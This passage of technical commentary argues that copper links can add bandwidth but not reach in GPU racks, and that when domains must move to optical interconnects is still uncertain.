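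Designers have also kept finding ways to get more bandwidth from copper, such as Rubin's two-way wires and Broadcom's co-packaged copper, but these don't extend its reach. Packing more GPUs into the same two metres helps but makes racks harder to power, cool and build, as the reported delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack suggests. The prediction that copper can't connect a domain across many racks is therefore better supported than the old predictions about pluggables. When domains will outgrow copper is much less certain, because operators can keep them at 72 or 144 GPUs until the optics are ready.
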